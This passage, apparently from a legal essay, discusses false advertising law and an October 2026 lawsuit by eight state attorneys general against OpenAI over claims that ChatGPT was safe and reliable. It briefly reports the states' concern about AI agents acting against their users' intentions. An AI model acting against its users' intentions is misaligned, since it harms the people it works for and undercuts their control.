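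False advertising can also be unlawful in itself. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly for claiming that its products were safe when they were not. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states also allege that the company falsely presented ChatGPT as generally trustworthy and reliable, and they raise concerns about agents that act against their users' intentions. To win on the first point, the states need to show that ChatGPT was less safe than OpenAI told parents it was, which they can do without settling whether it is a tool or an agent.
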